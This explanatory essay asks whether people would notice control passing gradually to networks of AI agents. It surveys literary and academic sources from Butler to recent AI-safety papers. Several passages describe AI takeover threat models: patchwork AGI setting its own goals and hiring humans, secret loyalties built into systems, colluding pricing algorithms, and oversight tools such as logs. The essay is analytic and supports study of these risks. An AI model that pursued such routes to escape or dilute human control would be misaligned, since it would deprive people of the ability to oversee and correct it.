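# Would humans notice control passing to an interconnected machine system before the transfer was complete?

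## The claim and its early history

Some writers hold that control over society could pass from people to a network of machines without anyone seizing power, and that nobody would notice until the change was complete. The idea is older than the electronic computer, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in it.

People who make the claim today usually have AI agents in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. For example, an agent told to "get me to Lisbon by Friday" searches for flights, pays, and rebooks if the airline cancels, whereas a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not an agent. An interconnected machine system is many AI systems and other software linked by messages, data, markets or infrastructure, so that no single one determines the outcome.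 For example, a shop's stock program might order coffee from a supplier's pricing program, which monitors an exchange where other programs bid for lorries. All these programs together determine the price on the shelf, so a shopkeeper who dislikes it can't fix it by switching off one machine.

In the more familiar story of sudden takeover, one AI system, or a coordinated group of them, quickly seizes control. The claim about networks does not require a single culprit or date. It resembles what recent writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, but it adds that people do not notice the loss as it happens.

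The claim rests on four premises.

1. A network can hold control. The joint working of many machines can settle what happens in a society, even if none of them has a plan for it.
2. Control can reach the network by steps that people accept. Each step saves money, time or trouble, so nobody has a strong reason to refuse it.
3. People do not recognise the shift while it is under way.
4. When they do recognise it, they can no longer reverse it.

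The claim needs all four. If people do see the shift coming and still can't stop it, that is a grim prospect but a different one. If they see it late and can still undo it, they have had a fright and lost some time. And because the claim is a conjunction, it is less likely than any of its parts. A reader who gave each premise an even chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would have to put the whole at one in sixteen. (The figure only illustrates the arithmetic. Nobody has measured these chances.)

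People can knowingly accept something, as most accept that they could not grow their own food. Evidence that people would tolerate machine control is therefore not in itself evidence that they would fail to notice it, though early writers often treat it as if it were.

### Comfort and custom

The novelist Samuel Butler gave the argument to an invented scholar in *The Book of the Machines* (1872), a treatise within his satirical novel *Erewhon*. The novel's narrator finds an unknown country that has outlawed machinery and translates the treatise that led to the ban. The treatise is heavily satirical. The scholar credits a potato with low cunning and wonders whether an eggshell counts as a machine, and at one point his writing is so obscure that the narrator gives up translating it. It is unclear how much of the argument Butler believed.

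The scholar argues that consciousness once arose on a planet that had none, so it could arise again in a new form. He adds that machines have made extraordinary advances in the last few hundred years, while animals and plants advance slowly. He fears the speed of this change rather than any existing machine, and he wants it "checked while we can still check it" by destroying the more advanced machines, even though they do no harm.

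Later he sets out his opponents' case for doing nothing, which is that the revolution is at least ten thousand years away and that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy. Most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. Custom is powerful, and the change will be so gradual that it will never offend anyone's sense of what is due to him. Bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and the interests of people and machines will never clash sharply enough to start a fight.

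That passage states two of the premises, that people accept the steps and that they do not see where the steps lead. But after setting out this case, the scholar declares that he has nothing in common with people who can argue in this way. The thought of his race being surpassed horrifies him, and he expects this horror to be so widespread that the country will halt all mechanical progress and destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years. In the novel, the Erewhonians take his advice. The book therefore forecasts a change too slow to notice, yet describes a nation that noticed it thousands of years early because one man wrote a treatise. Readers who know Butler through George Dyson, who revived the argument in the 1990s, may not expect that ending.

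The scholar is alarmed by how rapidly machines develop, yet the case for inaction rests on that development being slow. The two views are compatible if they use different timescales, since machines develop much faster than living things evolve but may hardly seem to change within one human lifetime.

The short story *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) skips the transfer and shows life long after it. People live underground, each alone in a small room, and the Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. The main character, Vashti, does not notice its hum because she was born hearing it. She would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world and offering another size would require vast alterations to the Machine, so she doesn't complain. When her son Kuno calls the Machine wearisome, she is vaguely shocked and hushes him. He answers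 that men made it and asks her to visit him in person, and she replies that she can scarcely spare the time. Air-ships still cross the sky nearly empty because keeping the service running is easier than stopping it.

A Central Committee of human beings still exists and publishes the book of instructions that everyone owns, but nobody directs the Machine. Later in the story, Forster explains that nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole, and that the better someone knows his own duties on it, the less he knows of his neighbour's. This is an early picture of a system that holds control without any mind, human or mechanical, in charge of it. When the music and the beds start to fail, people complain for a while and then get used to the faults.

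Forster's narrator blames the Machine for what follows. The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson instead attributes these people's destruction to the narrow and unreliable niche they adapted to, rather than to adaptation itself. On her reading, the story bears mainly on whether people could go back, and they cannot, because they have lost the means to live any other way. The story is weaker support for the idea that nobody would notice, since Kuno does. His mother's reaction shows why his noticing makes no difference, because she considers it bad manners to say such a thing aloud.

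### Too fast to correct, too complex to check

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote about the danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by describing a common and comforting assumption that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put into it, so people can step in and change its course whenever they like. He complained that many had dismissed Butler's prediction on that basis.

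His counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple version scored each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility. A learning version periodically reviewed its past games and adjusted those weights to match the games that had ended in wins. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had set up the learning but no longer knew in detail why the program chose one move over another.

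Wiener argued that people may be able to work out what a learning machine is doing, but possibly not until it has finished its task, when their criticism is no longer useful. The power to intervene is not enough by itself, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand because he receives no feedback about their position. Similarly, a supervisor who has a working off-switch but no information "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory set to produce as many bottles as possible. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

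Of the early arguments, Wiener's gives the strongest support to the premise that recognition comes too late. But he showed only that understanding can lag behind action, not that it usually does or must. The owner of a bottle factory can count his bottles. Whether he gets the warning in time depends on what he measures and how often he checks, both of which he can change.

Butler described a change too slow to notice and Wiener a machine too fast to catch, but a remark of Wiener's connects the two dangers. He wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. He then discussed processes far slower than a person, such as political history and the growth of science, in which an individual can survey only a small stretch. He did not apply the remark to a slow transfer of control to machines, but it readily applies, and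 it gives a reason besides habit why people might not notice a change spread over generations.

In *Summa Technologiae*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1964) took up the next difficulty, that supervisors might have both a switch and a report and still be unable to tell what they were looking at. Lem freely imagined cases in the book and used them as steps in an argument, though his fame as a novelist has made it easy to mistake for fiction. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, classes it among Lem's discursive works and argues that the science-fiction label long kept critics from taking Lem seriously.

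Lem began with a "black box", a regulator that people know only by what goes in and what comes out, mainly because nobody needs to know how it works inside. The management theorist Stafford Beer had proposed running a steel mill with such a device. Lem asked what would happen once competing companies each had one. A box that did its job too well might bankrupt every rival and bring down the national economy, though no designer had asked for that. This outcome would result from competition among the machines, and Lem's example is the closest any of these early authors comes to describing an interconnected machine system in the modern sense.

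The obvious remedy is a larger box that regulates the smaller ones. Lem called the result electrocracy and gave it two safeguards. The larger box is programmed to publish every change it intends to make, and a human advisory body can restrain it. He then considered two cases.

In one scenario, the box calculates that population growth will soon lower the standard of living. It identifies a harmless chemical that reduces fertility and proposes adding it to the drinking water. The safeguards work in this case because the advisers read the proposal and reject it.

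In the other, the box detects that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it reports the correlation, as it must. The advisers test the medicine on animals, find no effect on fertility and approve it. Neither they nor the box knows that the medicine causes a genetic mutation that is harmless alone but lowers fertility when combined with a second mutation, caused by a popular baldness remedy. The animal tests missed this because the animals had not taken the remedy. The box promotes the tooth medicine, and the birth rate drops over the generations. Nobody has lied or hidden anything. The box gives no warning because "it will not know itself what exactly it is doing".

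Lem thought most real decisions would be more like the tooth medicine than the drinking water. The advisers would seldom know whether to pull the brake, and if they pulled it whenever they were in doubt, the box would no longer be regulating anything.

The example shows how disclosure and a human veto can both work as designed and still fail, though the failure was not inevitable. The advisers had the correlation from the box but dropped the matter after one kind of test. They could have found the effect without knowing anything about genes by comparing births among people who took the medicine and people who didn't. Lem called the exercise a *reductio ad absurdum* of the idea of a ruling machine and was not making a forecast. He held that such rule was possible but undesirable. Assuming that people would have the choice, he concluded that they should use black boxes to study society and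 keep the decisions for themselves.

### One decision at a time

Two years later the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who went on to win a Nobel Prize, published a short book, *The Tale of the Big Computer*, under the name Olof Johannesson (Alfvén, 1966). It is a comic, fictional history of the world told by a cheerful chronicler in the far future. Much of it is farce, with schools that improve until they teach nothing and hospitals that turn into factories with conveyor belts. But no other early text describes the handover in such small steps.

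It starts with a company manager whose computers keep his books, then his stock. Soon they can work out the profit or loss from any plan he is considering, and his job shrinks to picking the largest figure. The calculation is too complex for him to check. One day an important choice comes up while he is on holiday, and he leaves it to the computer, since it can pick the largest figure too. The computer also reads the technical journals because there are too many for him to read. Selling has to be left to computers once they do the buying. Finally they draw up the plans as well as judging them, and the manager is left with business trips and lunches. He never makes a foolish decision, since each transfer is sensible given the one before it.

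The government also loses power. Its members are too busy staying in office to follow technical matters, and they approve a new computer without seeing from the wiring diagram that it will replace them. They find out too late that the government has "abolished itself", and they fail to regain power because none of them can program. Citizens then receive the right to vote on everything. Because the questions are hard, the computers list the best proposal first, and an "automatic voter" attached to each household's set votes for Proposal No. 1. Anyone may switch it off without penalty.

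All four premises appear in that plot, which makes the book the fullest early version of the claim, but some details fit the claim less well. The politicians miss the first transfer, while the technicians who designed the government's replacement know what it will do but never get the chance to explain. Midway through the book, the worldwide computer network collapses, most of humanity dies, and the survivors regain control and rebuild civilisation by hand. After open discussion, they deliberately give control away again because they have concluded that human lust for power caused the disaster. They hand over the maintenance of computers first and the building of them later. This second transfer proves final, and by the last pages the chronicler is cheerfully wondering whether society can afford to keep people at all.

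Alfvén also invented a "Sociological Complexity Theorem" for the book, supposedly a mathematical proof that human brains are too slow to organise a changing society. If it were true, handing control to computers would be reasonable, and much of the book's joke depends on how easily the chronicler's contemporaries believe the theorem.

In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a serious version of the same idea to a wide readership by reprinting a passage in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had taken it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician whose bombs killed three people. Joy called the killings criminally insane but said he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

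Kaczynski expected power to drift to machines without people deliberately handing it over or machines seizing it. As society's problems grew more complex and machines more capable, people would let machines make more of the decisions, simply because machine-made decisions turned out better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running would become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines would then be in effective control, meaning that their decisions would determine what happened in practice, whatever rights people kept on paper. People could not switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

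Kaczynski's passage concisely states two premises, that people accept the steps and that they cannot go back. Only the word "drift" bears on whether they would notice what was happening. A population could follow every stage of his sequence in the newspapers and still end up in the position he describes.

### Argument and imagination

Some of this is argument, which a reader can check for faulty reasoning and exceptions. People tend to adopt machines that give better results, and depending on those machines makes it harder to turn back. Wiener's point that a switch is useless without timely information holds for any supervisor of any process, and Lem's example of the tooth medicine extends it to supervisors who have the information but misread it. These points make it plausible that control could pass to machines through acceptable steps and be hard to recover.

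The early accounts of people failing to notice are mostly imagined. Forster and Alfvén could decide what their characters saw, yet both included someone who understands what is happening. Butler's forecast of an imperceptible change comes from a satirical scholar who does not want it believed, and it does not come true in the novel. Lem's advisers overlook an effect that he designed to escape their notice.

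None of the six texts offers evidence on whether real people would notice. They report no case in which a society missed a transfer of this kind, and no test of how well anyone detects one. The closest they come to an observation is Wiener's example of a checkers program. After a day or so of play, its programmer no longer fully controlled it, and he found out immediately because he lost the game.

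## A machine network or enhanced humans: who would hold control

If people in general lose control of their societies, a network of machines might gain it, but so might a single very capable machine or a small class of enhanced humans, people who have raised their abilities through genetic technology, drugs or brain implants. Some of these transfers would be easier to notice than others.

### The rival candidates

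The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. A computer might become "awake" and surpass people. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge listed Alfvén's story of the big computer among his sources. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

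He discussed networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification", which covers any gain in people's ability to find information and pass it on. He wrote that this work was advancing naturally and that in most cases its developers did not recognise it for what it was. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of the projects he listed and might lead to superhuman intelligence first.

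Vinge's account gives little support to the idea that nobody would notice. His developers don't realize that they are adding to intelligence, but the transition itself would be hard to miss, though people might not see it coming. He expected a runaway, with a post-human era following within months or even days. With enough networking, he wrote, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

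Vinge's waking network belongs to an older tradition of ideas about a "global brain", in which the world's people and their communication technology form one information-processing system. In the 1930s H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain", a constantly updated encyclopedia for the planet, and Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen later turned the idea into a research programme, while George Dyson and Kevin Kelly brought related ideas to general readers. Supporters hold that such a system organises itself and that nobody can command it, which matches the premise well. But they also see people as part of the brain, contributing their own judgement. As long as people do a good share of the thinking, it is odd to say that control has passed from them to machines.

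The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the routes more closely in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *SRG 4*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter, he thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He had little hope for brain implants, because they carry substantial health risks and would have to compete with eyes and ears, and because the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Networks and organisations were already improving gradually, as people found better ways to communicate and avoid bureaucratic failures.

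Bostrom called the far end of that process collective superintelligence. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. He also considered whether the internet could become superintelligent. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he called it "at least conceivable" that a web-based system missing only one necessary resource could "blaze up with superintelligence" when that last piece arrived. Bostrom thus described a gradual network made largely of people and a sudden one made largely of machines, but the claim that control could pass unnoticed requires a gradual network made largely of machines.

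Readers of Grace's summary argued about how a human organisation might turn into a machine system. One thought organisations could hardly become much more intelligent than they are. Another replied that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of people with better and better AI, but was told that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. If so, a company could become mostly mechanical while keeping its name, address and logo.

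In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari expected biotechnology and computing to produce a "small and privileged elite of upgraded humans" who would go on making many of the most important decisions, while everyone else became an inferior caste. David Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* goes further, describing "biohackers" who grow larger brains and fit them with neurochips. Harari expected both computer algorithms and the upgraded humans to dominate the inferior caste, which raises the question of which of the two would hold final control.

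### Žižek's doubts about the elite

In *The digital police state* (2019), which quotes Harari at length, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek asks whether *Homo sapiens* would give way to a post-human with godlike abilities or to a "quasi-omnipotent digital machine". He distinguishes three outcomes. People might merge into a shared global consciousness, which he calls the Singularity. Machines that are highly intelligent but not conscious might win. Or humanity might split into an upgraded elite and the rest.

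He considers the split the most realistic option but doubts that the elite would really be in charge. Its members would probably have to undergo genetic manipulation and digital monitoring themselves, so he asks how far they could control the machines that control them.

Žižek leaves this question open. A person can depend completely on a pacemaker and still decide where to go on holiday. To show that the elite had lost control, Žižek would need an example of machines shaping what its members want, as well as what they can do. He comes closest in discussing Harari's idea of a system that knows people better than they know themselves. If a machine registers all of someone's past frustrations and passing moods, Žižek asks, why shouldn't it vote on that person's behalf? An upgraded person could hand over their judgement in this way as easily as anyone else.

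Žižek rejects the idea of a merged consciousness as a dangerous myth. He argues that a large-scale link between minds could exist only as "a complex network of machines" that read people's mental states. On this view, a link between minds, one of the alternatives to the machine network, would itself be a machine network.

There are also technical reasons to doubt that minds could merge. Bostrom argued that each brain represents concepts in its own format, so one brain could not simply download from another. The blogger Bill Benzon, in *Has Žižek lost his mind or is he just lost in space?* (2020), points out that a brain has no input and output ports. A neuron has no way of distinguishing pulses that began in its own brain from those that began in someone else's, so he thinks a direct link might produce massive confusion rather than shared thoughts.

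Benzon's objection supports a different worry of Žižek's, that a wired person might not know what was happening to him. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, had said that nobody could read a user's thoughts unless the user willed it. In an extract from *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020) in the New Statesman, Žižek replies that an implant registers brain processes that people are not aware of when they think. A user might therefore feel entirely like himself and not know that someone was steering him. It is plausible that the user would not feel the steering, but other people could find out by examining the device and the signals it sends, and most patients would remember the operation.

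An elite of this kind would also need implants that do far more than the ones Žižek's argument started from. Musk announced Neuralink's first human patient in January 2024. The New Statesman reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the trials because the technology might help people with paralysis and other neurological conditions. Helping a paralysed patient operate a computer is a long way from making a healthy person cleverer than everyone else, so medical trials are weak evidence that a ruling class of implanted people will emerge.

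Žižek's argument about digital control applies even without implants. He begins with the German philosopher J. G. Fichte, who described a state in which the police know fairly well where every citizen is at every hour. Hegel mocked the plan because supervising each citizen would take at least half a dozen others, who would need supervisors too. Žižek observes that this practical objection no longer holds, since digital networks now do the recording.

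Žižek adds that Fichte's police controlled citizens openly from the outside, whereas people today supply the records themselves while they browse and shop. They experience these activities as free choices, and he thinks the greatest danger to freedom is a lack of freedom that people experience as freedom.

This goes further than Butler's argument from comfort, in which contented slaves accept a bargain, because Žižek's internet users don't feel that they have made one. Still, a person can know that a company is tracking him and feel free anyway. Žižek offers no evidence about what users know, and he draws on Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism", which describes the tracking in detail. His argument makes it plausible that people would not feel a loss of control, but it doesn't settle whether they would recognise one.

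### General capability from limited agents

In older versions of this scenario, a network becomes powerful by waking up, but a more recent hypothesis doesn't require an awakening. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. The paper defines AGI as a general-purpose AI system capable of any task that humans can routinely perform, and calls such a group a patchwork AGI.

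Human groups already work this way. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several reasons why they outperform their members. Teaching someone a task often takes less effort than leaving him to work it out, and people with different skills can make things that none of them could make alone, even a pencil. They can also catch one another's mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents would have further advantages. They can exchange information very quickly, many may be copies of the same model, and one coordinating agent can deal with all the others without layers of management.

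Their example is a financial report on a company, a job that may be beyond any single agent.

1. Agent A receives the task and divides it up.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can write and run code, uses those figures and the market news to analyse trends.
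5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone, but it can also fail in ways that are hard to trace to any member. If Agent C passes on a quarterly figure and Agent D takes it for an annual one, the report would be wrong even though each agent might pass a test on its own. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork hypothesis, identifies this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

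According to Tomašev and colleagues, developers combine agents mainly to improve performance and take on larger problems. Cost also favours such groups, because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find tools and pass work to one another. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow faster than the means of supervising it if connecting them becomes almost free.

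The paper also supports the premise about recognition. A developer can test a single model to see what it can do, but a patchwork may have no clear moment of arrival, and the researchers warn that people may not recognise it immediately. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for clusters of agents that settle into stable, heavy communication. They also allow that the change might be sudden if someone introduced a much better program for dividing up the work.

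A network could have all these abilities while people still controlled it. Somebody asked Agent A for the report and can discard it. Control would begin to shift if the network chose which companies to study and bought shares based on its own reports. The paper describes something close to this in a variant that includes people, where a group of agents might set the objectives itself and hire human experts for narrow tasks or physical work. Those people would still have jobs and wages, and to outsiders the arrangement might look much like any other firm with contractors.

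The hypothesis is still a forecast, and one argument for it has weakened since it was published. It rested partly on the limits of individual models, most of which could not then complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. If one model can write the whole financial report, a firm does not need Agents B, C and D. The argument from cost still applies, because a firm may prefer three cheap specialists to one expensive generalist.

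### Which of them would people see?

The candidates differ in how visible they would be while they were gaining control.

| | Enhanced elite | Single powerful machine | Machine network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few at first | One, or copies of one | Many programs with many owners |
| Speed of growth | Slow where it depends on children growing up | Possibly days, once a runaway begins | As fast as firms connect their systems |
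| Identifiable members | People with names and medical records | A known model and developer | Agents that can be copied, deleted and restarted |
| Where power sits | The posts its members hold | The data centres that run it | Spread over many firms and services |

Journalists and voters are used to looking for people. They can ask who sits on a board, who paid for a campaign and who sent their children to an expensive clinic. Those questions are of little use with a network, where each owner can truthfully say that he runs only a small part. A network can also grow quickly without being noticed if its growth consists of thousands of separate purchases that no one adds up.

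On the other hand, machines leave records. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate messages and payments between agents more easily than one machine's hidden reasoning. This advantage depends on somebody keeping and reading the records. The paper proposes tamper-proof logs and a registered owner for every agent, but many of its measures are not yet fully developed.

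The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined the hardest case for this comparison in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). Some people replace their bodies with mechanical ones and join their brains into compound minds, while others stay as they are. Bernal suggested that the enhanced humans might turn the world into a human zoo, managed so intelligently that its inhabitants do not know they are in one. In the kindest future Vinge could picture, people who declined enhancement might be given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves".

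The elite in Bernal's imagined zoo rules unnoticed, but the zoo describes life after the transfer. The first volunteers would have to undergo their operations in a world that ordinary people still ran. They might therefore be conspicuous while they gained control, and hidden only once they managed what everyone else could see. A network might escape attention while it grew and become obvious only when people tried to overrule it and failed. Bernal's case weakens the idea that only a network could rule unnoticed, but a network is still more likely to take control without being noticed.

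### Control without a goal

One reason to reject the network as a candidate is that it may have no aim. Taking control seems to require one, and a loose collection of stock and pricing programs has none in common.

A system can hold control in a weak sense without having any aim, as long as it settles outcomes that people would otherwise settle. A traffic jam, for example, determines when everyone gets home. Lem's competing black boxes held this kind of control when they ruined an economy that none of them had set out to harm. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research on a modern equivalent, in which pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market, without communicating with one another. The public then pays more, though no program needs a plan to overcharge.

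A network without a goal may still hold control if people depend on it, because dependence can prevent a change of course even when nothing resists it. Such a network would not resist new rules, just as a traffic jam does not stop a city from building a tram. If people could easily do without the network and change its rules whenever they liked, it would hold control only until they did.

Some networks might also acquire aims. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. For example, a committee can adopt a policy that none of its members would have chosen. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to AI and suggest that AI agents could form groups such as fully automated firms.

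If group agents count, people have long lived with powerful ones. The economist Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), describes corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as existing superintelligences, because they can do things no individual can. This makes the premise less exotic but also less alarming, since people do notice corporations, and they sue, regulate and sometimes break them up. Weyl worries about digital systems separated from people, because those lack the feedback that keeps a system stable. A corporation acts through employees, who can object, leak documents or resign, while a firm made of AI agents might have nobody in a position to do so.

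### People behind the machines

The absence of such employees could also suit a human ruler. What looks like control by machines may be control by a few people who direct them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but AI systems could replace many of them. The paper warns that a leader might deploy systems loyal only to him, or that developers might build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone.

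Writers on machine networks also suspect that powerful people would hold control through them. Vinge remarked that in politics, automated group decision-making "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". Žižek writes about a digital machine but names corporations and state security agencies as the enemy. Tomašev and colleagues fear that powerful human interests, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take over the central bodies needed to police a market of agents.

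A practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the machines would behave differently if the supposed rulers changed their minds. If so, the rulers control the network. Otherwise, they are in the position Žižek feared for his upgraded elite. In an intermediate case, the head of a company may be free to change anything about its AI agents except to switch them off, because competitors would take its customers within a month. The industry as a whole may then have no choice, even though each company head does.

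All of these can look the same from outside. A man whose bank refuses him a loan learns that "the system" has turned him down. The decision may come from a director's secret instruction, or from a rule that no director chose but every bank's software has converged on. To tell which, he would have to find out whether anyone at the bank could have decided otherwise. Until he does, his loss of control is evidence that somebody or something else has gained it, but not that a machine has. A secret instruction is easier to expose than a convergent rule, because the people who gave it and carried it out can talk.

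## What control is and when its transfer is complete

To say when control has passed to machines, we need a definition that separates losing control from ordinary disappointment, such as being refused a bank loan.

### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the writing about AI and loss of control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway don't count, so someone who aims for the sun to rise tomorrow doesn't control the sunrise. Success by luck doesn't count either, which excludes winning the lottery.

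On this definition, control depends on whether people can get what they care about, rather than on what they can command. People might therefore keep control without supervising every machine, as a shepherd controls a flock without directing each sheep. They might also lose control even though every machine follows its instructions, just as a farmer with a good harvest still goes hungry if he can't cook it.

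The answer also depends on whose control we mean, and over what. When a lorry skids off the road, its driver has lost control of it, but the delivery company can send another lorry and still deliver the parcels.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. The most basic is the ability to set goals and change them. A patient in a coma can't set any. A deadlocked parliament can't set them on the issue that divides it, though it may otherwise govern normally. A traveller who refuses to leave a blocked road misses his flight and loses his holiday, when a change of route would have saved it. An organisation can get stuck in the same way if it buys an expensive AI system built around one goal and then can't afford to change that goal.

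Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which repeats until people reach the goal. Each part can fail.

- Sensing fails when information is wrong, late or incomplete. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app will overlook elderly passengers who don't use the app.
- Deciding fails when people freeze, or when they have the right information and choose badly. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that a seal might fail in cold weather, but managers under pressure to keep to the schedule launched anyway.
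- Intervening fails when the action comes too late, goes to the wrong place or doesn't happen. The right antibiotic is of little use once the infection has spread.

Wiener's supervisor, with his off-switch but no timely information, has lost only the sensing part.

The loop also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. An office that easily answers one request for information may be unable to handle a thousand. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do. A powerful heater set never to run at full power leaves the room as cold as a weak one would.

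Finally, the parts of a system must work towards the goals of the whole. If a delivery company pays its drivers by the number of barcodes they scan at customers' doors, a dishonest driver can scan each parcel and keep it. Software can go wrong in a similar way. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs that automatically adjusted their prices, and the interaction between the programs drove the price of one book above $23 million, which prevented both sellers from selling it as they wanted to.

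The definition is so broad that, as Chin and colleagues accept, people lose some control whenever they miss a train, and governments lose some when they lose an election. Humans lose control in this sense every day, and nobody is alarmed. Chin and colleagues reply that the important question is whether people can recover from a failure, or whether it spreads and destroys their ability to pursue larger goals.

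The definition is harder to apply to humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues concede that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. Some writers conclude that people can't lose control because they never had it. The ozone layer is partial evidence against this view. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it is gradually recovering. But this shows only that humanity controlled one outcome once, so it is safer to ask about particular functions, such as lending or welfare, where someone can say what the goal was and whether people still achieve it.

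### A loss without a winner

Chin and colleagues argue that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at once. People could therefore lose control without machines gaining it, although the word "passing" suggests otherwise.

For example, AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, but verifying evidence is still difficult. A court that receives too much fake evidence may no longer be able to establish the facts, but no machine has gained that ability. In the Flash Crash of 2010, ordinary trading algorithms reacted to one another so quickly that they briefly crashed the stock market. Investors lost control of the prices their shares would sell for, and nobody else gained it. Chin and colleagues also cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the large language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault at one of these companies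 could stop many firms at once without benefiting anyone.

A network with no goals can't be in control in the sense that Chin and colleagues use, but people can still lose control to it, as they do to a traffic jam. The premise that a network can hold control therefore matters less than it first appears. The transfer is complete once humans no longer exercise effective control over the functions in question, whether or not anything else does.

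Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, approaches the question from the other side and asks whether people would lose power if machines gained it. They need not. In an example he takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a good basketball coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people.
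- Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People can suffer one of these without the others. Alfvén's citizens, with their automatic voters, are disenfranchised but comfortable. The idea that nobody would notice is most plausible in this case, because people soon notice when they can't get food but may still live pleasantly after losing their influence over civilisation. Domination can also be hard to see, because on one view that Bales discusses, it requires only that the machines be able to control people, even if they never do.

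Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. But he is writing about AI systems that actively seize power. He briefly mentions, then sets aside, the possibility that widespread AI might instead make the world too complex for people to understand and shape. That possibility is much closer to the claim about networks, so his doubts about a seizure of power aren't evidence about how likely a gradual loss is.

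In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues divide losses of control into three degrees, by severity and by how hard they are to contain. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control can cause great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as one that ends in human extinction.

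A painless but permanent transfer fits this scale badly. It would cause too little suffering to count as a bounded loss, and it would not count as a deviation because people could not contain it. It would count as a strict loss only if losing control were itself one of the worst things that could happen. People disagree about whether it is, and Alfvén's cheerful chronicler would certainly think it is not.

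### The Crown and the Cabinet

Nominal control is the formal right to decide or overrule, and effective control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose effective control while they still have nominal control.

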